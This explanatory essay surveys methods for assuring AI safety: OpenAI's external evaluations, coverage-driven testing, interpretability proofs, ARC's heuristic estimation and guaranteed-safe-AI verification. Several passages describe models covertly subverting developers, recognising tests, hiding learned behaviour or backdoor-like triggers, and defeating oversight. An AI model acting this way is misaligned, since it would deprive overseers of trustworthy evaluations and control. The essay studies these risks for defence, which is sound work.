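In November 2026 OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases, and it gave four outside organisations access to check parts of its work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Transluce will look for gaps in its alignment evaluations. Apollo Research will assess four claims about subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developers. The blogger thezvi lists them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

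1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The third claim depends on the fourth, because a search of the records that finds no attempts proves little if a model can plan subversion without leaving traces. OpenAI's own evidence is weakest for the fourth claim, since the company found Astra harder to monitor than Sol. The second claim depends on whether the models recognise when they are being evaluated.

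Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions. thezvi objects that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. The limits on evidence matter to readers as much as the limits on access, since readers who can't see the evidence for a conclusion have to trust Apollo's judgement.

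InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes another OpenAI proposal, that every developer should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models exceed an agreed level of capability. OpenAI does not say who would enforce this.

### Coverage-driven verification

A pass rate does not show which situations the tests left out. Yoav Hollander, who helped to invent coverage-driven verification for computer chips and later worked on autonomous vehicles, proposes to use the method on AI models. It works as follows:

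1. Engineers list the dimensions along which situations differ. For a vehicle these include the manoeuvre, the surrounding traffic and the weather. Each combination of values is a "bucket".
2. They run many tests in simulation, and programs called checkers decide whether the behaviour in each test was acceptable.
3. They direct further tests at empty buckets and at those with failures.
4. They turn each failure into new dimensions, tests and checkers, and record whatever remains untested as a known risk.

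For a language model, the dimensions could include the kind of operation, who requested it and how the model should react. When AISI tested Astra, for example, it found a problem with automated replies to requests for permission. Under Hollander's method, developers would add "automated reply" as a value and combine it with payments, deleted files and messages to strangers. If they trained the model only on the original case, it might still fail in the others.

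Hollander also recommends that developers return to the last version of the model before a problem arose, try a different training method and repeat the tests under pressure. Like makers of autonomous vehicles, they could first release a system for a narrow set of situations and extend its use as the tests cover more.

One difficulty is the number of buckets, since ten dimensions with ten values each give 10 billion combinations. Covering every pair of values is much easier because there are only 4,500 pairs, but those tests could still miss a failure that needs three particular conditions. Even a test in every bucket would not be a proof, as the grid that missed the spike showed.

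Choosing the dimensions is harder for a language model than for a vehicle, because roads and weather vary in familiar ways, while a model with access to a computer can do almost anything software can do. OpenAI's long-running model failed in ways the existing evaluations had not captured, and a coverage map made by the same people might have had the same gaps. AISI found that information from earlier incidents helps testers assess a new model, but it describes finding new kinds of failure as an urgent open question.

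Coverage alone also does not stop a model from recognising tests. Hollander concedes that a scheming model could in theory defeat any method of oversight. He says that improving a model that already mostly behaves well resembles ordinary safety engineering, while defending against one that works against its developers resembles security and is much harder. He argues that simulated scenarios make frequent spot checks easy to run, so a scheming model would constantly risk exposure. These checks help only if the model cannot tell them from real use.

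## Explanations of a network's inner workings as evidence

A model that recognises tests can pass all of them and still be unsafe, so some researchers look for evidence in its weights instead. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights what algorithm it carries out. A good explanation can make a proof about the network much shorter, as it did for the small network.

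The earlier proof that y never exceeds 2 went through three cases. But for any two numbers a and b, ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) is the largest of 0, a, b and a + b. With a = x1 + x2 and b = x1 - x2, this gives

y = max(0, x1 + x2, x1 - x2, 2·x1)

None of these four numbers exceeds 2 when both inputs lie between -1 and 1, so y doesn't either. This short proof required someone to notice the pattern, and it required the pattern to be exact, but trained networks usually follow a pattern only approximately.

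### A network that finds the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one layer with a single attention head and no ReLU units. On average, they are right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs. Gross and colleagues wanted to prove, for each model, that its accuracy over all these inputs is at least some number b. Accuracy is an average, but the same kind of theorem can use any exactly defined score.

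The simplest proof is to run the model on every input. This gives the exact accuracy and takes about 2^47 (140 trillion) arithmetic operations. Gross and colleagues limited inputs to four numbers because this brute-force proof is not feasible for longer inputs.

To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues first worked out how one of the models computes its answer, then confirmed that the others work the same way. The attention head gives larger numbers higher scores. Each increase of 1 adds about 1.24 to a number's score, which multiplies its attention relative to the other numbers by about 3.4. The head then copies whatever it attends to into the output. More than 99.99% of the attention goes to the 50 on the input 40, 50, 40, 40, but only about 53% does on 49, 50, 49, 49. The order of the numbers hardly matters, since removing the part of the score that depends on position changed average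 accuracy by no more than 0.01 percentage points. Copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, and all four numbers are that small in about 0.01% of inputs.

### What each piece of understanding saves

The first shortcut is to check only inputs that contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For example, the input 12, 50, 30, 7 has simpler relatives such as 12, 50, 12, 7 and 30, 50, 30, 7. Gross and colleagues prove that if a model of this type is right on all the relatives of an input, it is also right on the input itself. Because order hardly matters, the proof can also assume the worst order instead of checking each one. This "cubic" proof takes four million times fewer operations than brute force and still establishes an accuracy of 95.3%. (The name refers to how its cost grows with the range of numbers.)

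Reducing the computation further requires using more of the explanation. Numbers far below the largest get almost no attention, so a proof can treat them all as one case and assume the worst about what they contribute. It can also bound parts of the network separately. The resulting "sub-cubic" proof cuts the number of operations by another factor of 16, but it guarantees an accuracy of only 70.2%.

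The strength of the bound depends heavily on how the proof separates the parts. Suppose one part contributes -y, where y lies between 0 and 10, and another contributes y plus some amount between 0 and 0.1. Their sum is never negative, but adding their separate minimums gives a bound of -10. If we first move the second part's average, y + 0.05, to the first part, the minimums become 0.05 and -0.05, which add up to a bound of exactly 0. Without this step, the sub-cubic proof establishes an accuracy of 34.9% instead of 70.2%.

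Another shortcut concerns the table of attention scores, which has one entry for each pair of a last number and an attended number. The score depends almost entirely on the attended number, and this pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. A proof can therefore treat the score as depending only on the attended number and bound how far the actual scores deviate from this rule. Such a proof establishes an accuracy of 67.5%, or 28.4% with a cruder bound on the deviation.

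| Proof | Understanding it uses | Operations | Proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | none | 2^47 | 99.92% | 2^30 |
| Cubic | order hardly matters, and attention blends what it reads | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | much smaller numbers get little attention | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Simplified attention | scores depend only on the attended number | 2^22 | 67.5% | 2^12 |

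The last column counts the unexplained dimensions, which are the values one would still need to measure to describe the model completely if the explanation were right. Brute force uses no explanation, so all 64 output scores must be measured for each of the 2^24 inputs. Across 102 ways of constructing a proof, those that left fewer dimensions unexplained tended to produce shorter proofs. At the size of the 151 models, however, the last step in the table saves no computation. It would save computation only with a larger range of numbers.

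Gross and colleagues also found that proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds for models that followed the simple attention rule more closely. In the clearest case, this accounted for 41% of the variation between models. A proof can therefore test an explanation, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for this purpose, whatever method produced the explanation. Researchers turn the explanation into a program that calculates a worst-case bound. The tightness of the bound measures the explanation's accuracy, and the length of the calculation measures its simplicity. This test is stricter than asking whether an explanation sounds plausible, because a plausible mistake will usually produce a poor bound.

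### Why leftover errors block larger proofs

If a model is right 99.92% of the time, a proof that it is right at least 70% of the time gives little assurance to someone who needs to rely on it. The gap comes from the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out. These parts are small, but a proof has to cover the case where they combine in the most harmful way possible.

Suppose a calculation contains 100 leftover errors of 0.01 each. They add up to 1 if they all have the same sign, but the total is usually below 0.2 if their signs are random. A proof can use the smaller figure only if it shows that the errors mostly cancel, and there may be no short explanation of why they do.

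The table of attention scores is the product of several matrices, and applying the simple rule to the finished table leaves a small error. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, which takes less computation, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proven accuracy became useless. They speculate that many networks have no short, understandable explanation of why small errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, better interpretability would not be enough to extend these proofs to the deep networks where bound propagation already fails.

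The models in this experiment were also unusually simple, with one layer and none of the normalisation or ReLU-type layers of ordinary transformers. Even so, Gross and colleagues could not find a much shorter proof for the copying step, and report that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the models.

### Arguments that new information can overturn

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded this experiment, concluded that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes heuristic explanations instead. A proof has to rule out every harmful interaction between the unexplained parts of a network, whereas a heuristic explanation assumes that those parts have no pattern until someone points one out.

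Mathematicians often rely on estimates they have not proved. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but that is the obvious estimate if one has no reason to expect any digit more often than another. Unlike a proof, the estimate would have to change if somebody found a pattern in the digits.

The network with the spike shows how such an argument can go wrong. The weights of its three extra units add up to zero, so a first heuristic argument might be that the units cancel out. That argument fails once somebody points out that the units bend at different values of x1.

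ARC also produced a heuristic explanation for the models that find the largest number. It roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the leftover errors instead of assuming the worst case. The resulting estimates are much closer to the models' true accuracy than the proven bounds are, but unlike those bounds, they can be too high.

### Surprise accounting

Jacob Hilton of ARC described a way to score heuristic explanations called surprise accounting. It measures surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing on a particular side. An event with probability p has a surprise of log2(1/p) bits. The score of an explanation is

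total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first term counts how many things in the explanation just happened to work out. A lower total is better.

Consider a circuit with two inputs, a and b, each TRUE or FALSE:

(a AND b) OR ((NOT a) OR (NOT b))

It returns TRUE for all four combinations of inputs. With no explanation, each result was equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so the total is 4 bits.

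One explanation is that the last step is an OR, which returns TRUE for three of its four possible inputs. Specifying that the step is an OR and not an AND takes 1 bit. The four results then have a surprise of 4·log2(4/3), or about 1.66 bits, for a total of about 2.66 bits.

A complete explanation is that the second half is the exact opposite of the first, so one of them is always TRUE. By Hilton's way of counting, this costs 5 bits:

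- 1 for the final OR
- 1 for the AND in one half that corresponds to an OR in the other
- 2 because a and b each have a NOT in only one half
- 1 because the results of the two halves enter the final OR in the same way, with no NOT on either

No surprise remains, so the total is 5 bits. The complete explanation amounts to a proof, but it scores worse than no explanation because a circuit this small has too few results to explain.

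Hilton's own example has the same structure with eight inputs, so there are 256 results to explain:

| Explanation | Its own surprise | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last step is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOTs in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND also has an OR opposite it | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The complete explanation is by far the best here, but the third row shows why it may be hard to find. The pattern of NOTs takes 15 bits and makes the two halves only slightly more likely to disagree, which raises the estimated chance of TRUE from 75% to 78.1%. This step hardly changes the total, but it is needed before the pattern of ANDs and ORs can explain everything, so a program that searches for explanations could easily stop one step too early.

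The two-input circuit also suggests a problem for safety. Surprise accounting ranks the explanation that leaves 1.66 bits of surprise above the one that leaves none. Someone who needs the circuit never to return FALSE would want the one that leaves none, so they should look at the remaining surprise as well as the total.

### Estimating behaviour without running the network

If a heuristic explanation captures how a network works, it should also predict what the network does on average. ARC has therefore turned to the more easily measured problem of estimating a network's average output from its weights. The talk *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Running such a model thousands of times in 2026 would reveal nothing unusual.

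For the small network, the calculation takes two lines. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then x1 + x2 and x1 - x2 are also normal, with standard deviation √2. The average of ReLU(z) for a normal z with mean 0 and standard deviation σ is σ/√(2π), so h1 and h2 each average 0.564 and y averages 1.128. Estimating the average of y by sampling would take about 14,000 runs to reach a typical error of 0.01.

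In a deeper network, the values that leave the first layer do not follow a normal distribution, so this formula is not exact for the second layer. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, describe each layer's values by their averages, their correlations and further numbers called cumulants, which measure how far the distribution departs from normal. Their program calculates each layer's numbers from those of the layer before. Keeping more cumulants usually makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

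Wu and colleagues tested this on networks with random weights and 256 units per layer. For the same amount of computation, their method's squared error was about 1,000 times lower than sampling's with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. They also proved that for any fixed depth, the method beats sampling once the layers are wide enough, though the proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions, not ReLU.

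The results for rare events matter most for safety. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in a network with a test of whether a value exceeds 3, then estimated how often it does. An event that happens once in 570,000 runs will almost certainly not appear in 5,695 samples. With a similar amount of computation, the weight-based method estimated such probabilities with a typical error below 30%. A developer could in principle use such estimates to train a network to make a dangerous event less likely, even if the event had never occurred.

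All of this concerns networks with random weights. The method assumes that the weights don't work together, but training changes them so that they do. Wu and colleagues successfully used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, though slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training.

ARC conjectures that similar methods exist far more widely. Its matching sampling principle is that any computation with a random input has a "mechanistic" estimator that performs at least as well as sampling. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, December 2026) reports on a stronger conjecture, that some such estimator always beats sampling by at least a modest factor. The paper presents estimators that do so for several mathematical problems, including estimating the share of solutions to random logic puzzles. But an internal OpenAI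 model found a counterexample to the general claim. The counterexample rules out only a guaranteed advantage over sampling, so the matching sampling principle could still hold.

### The 2026 contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd tested these methods in an open competition, the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge. According to AIcrowd, each entry is a program that receives the weights of a random network and estimates the average value of every unit in the network's last layer. The score depends on the squared error and on how much of a fixed computing budget the program uses. Entrants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best possible methods to avoid sampling altogether.

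The networks in Phase 1 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge had 32 layers of 256 units, and the budget was enough to run each network about 65,000 times. Sampling did better than ARC had hoped. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* states that the best methods in Phase 1 "tended to be based on variations of sampling".

According to the entrant jamesrahenry, who came 133rd of 311, several teams replaced random inputs with 66,048 directions spread as evenly as possible. Others saved computation by identifying units that are always zero or always active and concentrating on the rest. Such methods go beyond plain sampling by exploiting the network's structure, but they still run the network to get an answer.

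The formula-based methods seem to have lost because of their approximations rather than poor programming. One team replaced every approximation in the standard method with the true value, which they could do because they had built the test. Even this version would have placed only about fifth. Two other teams found that multiplying the formula's answer by about 0.992 made the result three times better, but nobody could explain why. That constant improves the prediction without helping anyone understand the network, and the Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* put less value on methods that rely on such tuned constants.

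The Phase 1 ranking has some weaknesses as evidence. The organisers removed two top entries whose scores no known method could explain. Entrants could also tune their programs to the 50 public networks, which were unusually easy. AIcrowd was still re-evaluating the entries on other networks when Phase 2 began. Most of the high scorers published nothing about their methods.

For Phase 2, AIcrowd made the networks wider and shallower, with 16 layers of 1,024 units, to make methods like that of Wu and colleagues more competitive. This is a sensible way to encourage work on those methods, but it makes Phase 2 a less neutral comparison of formulas and sampling. In jamesrahenry's measurements, the two were almost equally good on networks of the Phase 1 size, but with 1,024 units per layer, formulas stayed ahead even beyond 48 layers. A win for formulas in Phase 2 would therefore mostly confirm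 that they work well on wide networks.

Combining estimates from the weights with estimates from sampling may be better than choosing between them. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes a Phase 2 entry that takes 75% of its estimate from the weights and 25% from sampling, and reports an error about 25% below the entry's baseline on the public networks.

### When to trust a heuristic explanation

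The main objection to ARC's approach is that there is no agreed rule for when a heuristic explanation is good enough. No program can check such an explanation the way it could check a finished proof, and someone might later notice a pattern that overturns it.

Surprise accounting was meant to help, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledges in *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* that it is still informal. One commenter on the LessWrong copy objects that surprise accounting would measure the quality of explanations without showing how heuristic arguments lead to a better understanding of a system. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer of ARC writes that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic" and that its researchers don't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of using structure in a network. He adds that continued failure to find one they do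 fully understand would be "a huge red flag".

One of ARC's two replies comes from Hilton, who suggests comparing the total surprise of an explanation with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. If they match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. He could apply this to his circuit because he had built it himself, choosing one half at random and making the other its opposite. Applying it to a trained network would require working out how much selection training had applied, which nobody has yet done for a realistic model.

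Winer replies that when a heuristic argument fails, a better one can explain the failure. His example is estimating how many numbers below 2^30 have an even number of prime factors. Treating each number as a separate coin toss gives an estimate of half. Nobody has proved that the numbers behave independently, but Winer argues that if they don't, there must be some pattern a person could point out and add to the estimate.

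This may well be true, but the existence of a correction doesn't guarantee that anyone will find it before the model is in use. The objection is most serious for a model that has learned in training to hide something, because the pattern that would overturn the reassuring explanation is then hard to see.

Winer recognises a version of this problem. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no practical analysis of its code reveals more than running it would. If someone could do this to a network's weights, studying the finished weights would reveal no more than running the network. ARC therefore plans to monitor training and record each new structure as it forms. A developer could do that for its own models, but a customer or regulator who received only the finished weights could not.

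## Proving the safety of the system around the network

The network with the spike can set a speed above 4 metres per second when the limit is 2.5. An engineer can prevent this without retraining or even understanding the network, by putting one line of ordinary code between the network and the motors:

speed = min(y, 2.5)

The speed never exceeds 2.5, whatever the network computes. The proof doesn't use the weights, so it also holds for a network with a trillion of them, or for one whose weights nobody can interpret.

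A fixed speed limit is not enough if the safe speed depends on how close people are. The software around the network then also needs a description of how the robot and nearby people can move.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for approaches that combine three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The AI can remain a black box if its outputs take effect only after the verifier approves them.

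Suppose a robot is 4 metres from a person, and a large neural network proposes driving towards that person at 2 metres per second for one second. The check could go as follows:

1. The world model lists what could happen. The robot may go up to 5% faster than commanded, and the person may walk in any direction at up to 1.6 metres per second. When the robot brakes, it loses 3 metres per second of speed each second.
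2. The specification requires that the robot never come within 0.5 metres of the person while it is moving.
3. The verifier calculates the worst case. In one second the robot may travel 2.1 metres and the person may walk 1.6 metres towards it, which leaves a gap of 0.3 metres. The verifier rejects the action.

The network then proposes 1 metre per second. At that speed, the gap after one second would be at least 1.35 metres. Braking would take up to 0.35 seconds, in which the robot would cover another 0.18 metres and the person 0.56. At least 0.6 metres would remain, so the verifier approves. The verifier has to include the braking because it may reject the network's next proposal, and the robot must then be able to stop safely.

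This world model does not try to predict what the person will do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people this way because an accurate model of human behaviour would be too complex to understand. In their formal definition, a world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The verifier has to account for every distribution in the set.

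The proof fails to protect someone who runs at 3 metres per second, since the robot could then hit them within the first second. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the system for signs that the world model is wrong and switching to a simpler backup if they appear. They also give a formula for the remaining risk. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe for n steps stays safe in reality with probability at least

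(1 - ε)^n

If the robot takes one step per second and the chance of a world-model error at each step, ε, is one in 10,000, the proof guarantees only about a 70% chance of a safe hour. If ε is one in a million, the chance rises to 99.6%. By the rule of three, supporting that smaller value requires about three million independent observations without a model error, so the guarantee for the real robot is limited by how well its world model has been tested.

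Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A simulator that is itself a black-box neural network ranks low. Models that experts have fully audited rank higher, and models derived by proof from the laws of physics rank higher still. Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers. For more complicated environments, a language model could write the world model as a program for experts to check.

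This may be easier than proving something about the network directly, because a world model can be much simpler than the network. Dalrymple and colleagues compare it to chess, whose rules are much simpler than any program that plays it well. In the robot example, the world model took three sentences, whereas the network that plans the route might have billions of weights. But Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that we can only learn from experience whether interpretable world models are easier to build than interpretable networks in a given field.

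### The claim that proof is the only path

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that building AI to provably satisfy human requirements is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work). Under their proposal, even an AI that nobody understands could be required to prove that each action it recommends is safe. Chips would not run programs without the required proofs, and other hardware would have similar checks.

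Their example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design and release a deadly virus. Under their proposal, the design program would produce only designs that are provably safe for humans. Data centres would run only certified AI programs, and both DNA synthesis machines and the drones meant to spread the virus would operate only with a proof of safety. The group would have to get past all these barriers.

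Tegmark and Omohundro distinguish a world that happens to turn out safe from one in which people have extremely high confidence that it is safe. If only a proof counts as a guarantee of safety, the claim that only proofs can provide one is almost true by definition. The substantial claim is that the necessary proofs are feasible. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include both Tegmark and Omohundro, are more cautious. They accept upper bounds on the probability of harm as well as proofs, and they recommend combining these with tests and red teaming.

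### Vericoding

In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) proposes using the most powerful neural networks to discover algorithms and write them as ordinary programs with proofs, then deploying those programs instead of the networks. Tegmark calls this vericoding, in contrast to "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in plain English and accepts whatever the AI writes.

In vericoding, a human writes the specification, an AI writes both the program and a proof that it meets the specification, and a small program checks the proof. For the speed limiter, the human might begin with this specification in Dafny, a language for writing programs together with proofs:

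```
method Limit(v: real) returns (s: real)
  ensures s <= 2.5
```

Here v is the speed the network asks for, s is the speed the motors receive, and "ensures" introduces a postcondition. An AI could satisfy this specification with a program that always returns 0, so that the robot never moves. The human can rule this out with a second condition:

```
  ensures v <= 2.5 ==> s == v
```

This requires the program to return any speed within the limit unchanged. But when v is 3, the program may still return -100 and send the robot backwards at full power. A third condition, that s must equal 2.5 whenever v is above 2.5, rules this out. The specification is now as long as the program, so vericoding saves no work here. It is more useful for a fast sorting program, for example, because the requirement that the output contain the same items as the input, in sorted order, stays short however complicated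 the program becomes.

The AI's part is harder for a longer program. If the program has a loop, for example, the AI usually has to find a statement that is true on every pass through the loop and strong enough to imply the postcondition. The human needs only the proof checker, which Tegmark says takes 300 lines of Python.

That figure applies to proofs written out in full. Dafny instead uses an automatic solver for most of the reasoning and accepts its result, so users have to trust a much larger program. Verus, a similar tool for the Rust programming language, also uses a solver. Lean, which mathematicians also use, produces complete proofs that a small separate program can check.

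### How often AI succeeds

The largest published comparison is *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which contains 12,504 specifications. Tegmark, who worked on it, gives these success rates:

| Language | Specifications | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Rust with Verus | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

The tasks differ between languages, so the table alone doesn't show that Dafny is easier. A smaller test in *A benchmark for vericoding* used a single collection of about 157 problems for both languages. GPT-5 solved 76.4% of them in Dafny and 30.7% in Verus, which suggests that the language itself makes a large difference. When a plain-English description of each task was added, GPT-5's rates fell to 68.8% in Dafny and 22.4% in Verus.

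AI does better when the program already exists and only the proof is missing. Tegmark reports that success on this task rose from 68% to 96% in a year, though the 96% appears to combine results from several models. On 782 Dafny programs, the best single model, Claude Opus, succeeded on 89.2%, and at least one of the seven models tested succeeded on 96.8%. Combining models is reasonable here because the proof checker identifies the valid attempts, whereas a user with seven different answers to most other questions wouldn't know which one to trust.

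These results date from September 2025, and current models would probably do better. The thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses the same collection as its main broad benchmark and adds a second, in which a model must complete or repair Lean proofs within an existing software project. The second is closer to professional work, where a proof may depend on definitions in many other files. Both benchmarks supply the specification, so a high score doesn't show that a model can work out what the user wants.

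### Whether anyone can model the physical world

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues in detail against the physical side of this programme. Its first premise is that proofs concern symbols, whereas the threats are in the physical world. NASA engineers used formal verification on the software that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. The proof ruled out certain software faults but did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis Dickson cites attributes only about a fifth of the risk of failure to software.

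In the discussion below the post, Omohundro replied that engineers already build bridges that last for centuries by following rules about materials and loads. A program could prove that a new design follows those rules, and anyone could check the proof. Another participant objected that the rules only work when the designer wants the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could probably find a design that follows every rule and still falls down. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would not withstand powerful adversaries, and argued that proofs should cover every action available to a stated class of attackers. This guarantee would be stronger, but it requires a much more complete world model than the existing rules provide.

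*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an older version of the objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warns that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Omohundro answers that known physics already covers everything that happens in ordinary conditions on Earth. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a specification can forbid the AI from creating conditions in which the theories might fail. The more serious difficulty is calculation, because even if the basic equations are right, nobody can use them to work out what a new virus would do to a human body.

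Dickson's second premise is that the worst threats are too complex to model. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Dickson concludes that nobody will be able to prove any time soon whether an arbitrary DNA sequence is harmful.

One commenter on Dickson's post replies that Dalrymple and colleagues also propose something much narrower, DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. Omohundro similarly suggests that a machine should accept only sequences digitally signed by an authority that has approved them. The proof would then require no biology, because it would show that the machine never runs without a valid signature.

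This is a good defence of the narrower proposal, but Dickson didn't invent the stronger one. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe an AI that verifies that the risk from any given sequence stays below a bound, and Tegmark and Omohundro require designs that are provably safe for humans. The signature check relies on the authority to judge whether a sequence is dangerous. If its experts approve a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine will make it even though the proof is correct.

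The third premise is that nobody can collect enough data to use such models. Google researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain in 2024, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes). Omohundro replies that a proof often doesn't need a detailed simulation. For example, conservation of energy limits how far a weight on an ideal spring can move, so there is no need to calculate its path. In the robot example, the verifier likewise needed the person's top speed, not a map of their brain. But this works only if a simple bound on the danger exists, and no one has such a bound for what a person might do after reading a persuasive message.

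Dickson also expects AI's help to arrive too late. He accepts that AI will get better at proving theorems, but sees little sign that it will soon produce the world models. Vericoding results support both points, because they show rapid progress on proofs for specifications that somebody else has supplied. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that turning everything a network has learned into readable code may require AGI, by which time it could be too late.

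A buyer who has checked a proof about a machine still has to find out whether it describes the machine they are using. A manufacturer could have changed the circuits, and someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the computer at all. Omohundro and Tegmark propose hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering, so that it can no longer identify itself as genuine. This would help against later tampering, but buyers would still have to trust the factory or inspect its work. Physical effects in hardware can also invalidate a proof about software. Omohundro mentions Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads some memory cells so often that neighbouring cells change their values. These changes can't be predicted from a proof about the program's logic.

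### Does a world model only move the problem?

*Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) raises three objections. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests programs on random inputs. He says he likes formal verification but thinks many papers claim too much for it.

His first objection is that even a small language model has far too many weights for a useful proof, and that treating rounded numbers as exact makes the conclusions irrelevant. This is a strong argument against trying to prove properties of a language model's weights. It doesn't apply to a verifier that checks each proposed action, because such a verifier never analyses them.

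The second objection is that showing the world model is accurate may be as hard as showing the AI is safe. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection. One of their three replies is that the verifier can take uncertainty about the world model into account. Another is that any argument for safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. In the robot example, for instance, an engineer can see the figure of 1.6 metres per second and object that children run faster, whereas the same assumption could be hidden in a large set of test results.

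The remaining reply starts from the most worrying scenarios, in which an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a verifier has to rule out every harmful outcome. A burglar who knows about one broken window can get into a house without knowing whether the other windows are locked. The AI's knowledge might also be spread over billions of weights in a form that no person could audit.

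Hatfield-Dodds is right that the uncertainty remains, but moving it from the network to the world model can still be useful. Checking how fast people walk is much easier than checking how a network will behave in every situation. But for a chatbot that gives medical or political advice, the world model would have to cover how people respond to what they read, so moving the uncertainty there would not make the problem easier.

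### Whether verified programs could replace the network

Hatfield-Dodds's third objection concerns AI that writes verified software. He supports the work but doesn't think it can replace research on the safety of AI itself. He expects ordinary programs to perform worse than networks on the tasks where machine learning is strongest. Developers will therefore keep using networks for them, and somebody will have to deal with the risks.

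Tegmark hopes that AI will eventually turn more of its knowledge into programs. He notes that cats can't write code, while people can express a modest part of their knowledge as code, and conjectures that this share grows with intelligence. In an earlier talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, he described an automated method that extracted an addition algorithm from a trained network as Python code. A proof in Dafny then showed that the algorithm works for all numbers, including those outside the training data.

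Addition is a favourable case because people already knew a short algorithm and an exact specification for it. Recognising a cat or translating a sentence has no such specification, so it is unclear what a proof about a program for either task would establish. Tegmark's comparison with animals is suggestive, but people would need to be able to turn a much larger share of knowledge into code before networks became unnecessary.

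Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that AI will remain a tool that people consult. Once a tool can suggest the best next action, someone can turn it into an agent by running it in a loop that carries out each suggestion and asks for another. Omohundro would answer that computers and machines should refuse any action without a proof. That works for machines that check for proofs, but a developer who wants an agent could run it on older hardware that doesn't. As a legal remedy, Tegmark has proposed banning AGI that has no quantitative safety bounds.

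### From physical threats to software

The research programme has since moved towards software. Safeguarded AI is a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the British government body where Dalrymple worked when the 2024 paper appeared. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the paper, has taken over as programme director. In 2026 ARIA published a second version of the programme's thesis and invited funding applications for cyber-hardening, or making software harder to attack.

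Omohundro's replies to Dickson show a similar shift in emphasis. He and Tegmark mainly wanted software, hardware and institutions that a hostile AI cannot exploit. He wrote that they did not see deciding which DNA is safe or detecting bad thoughts in a large network as the easiest place to start. The world model needed to rule out exploits can be much simpler, because it describes computers, which people designed to follow exact rules.

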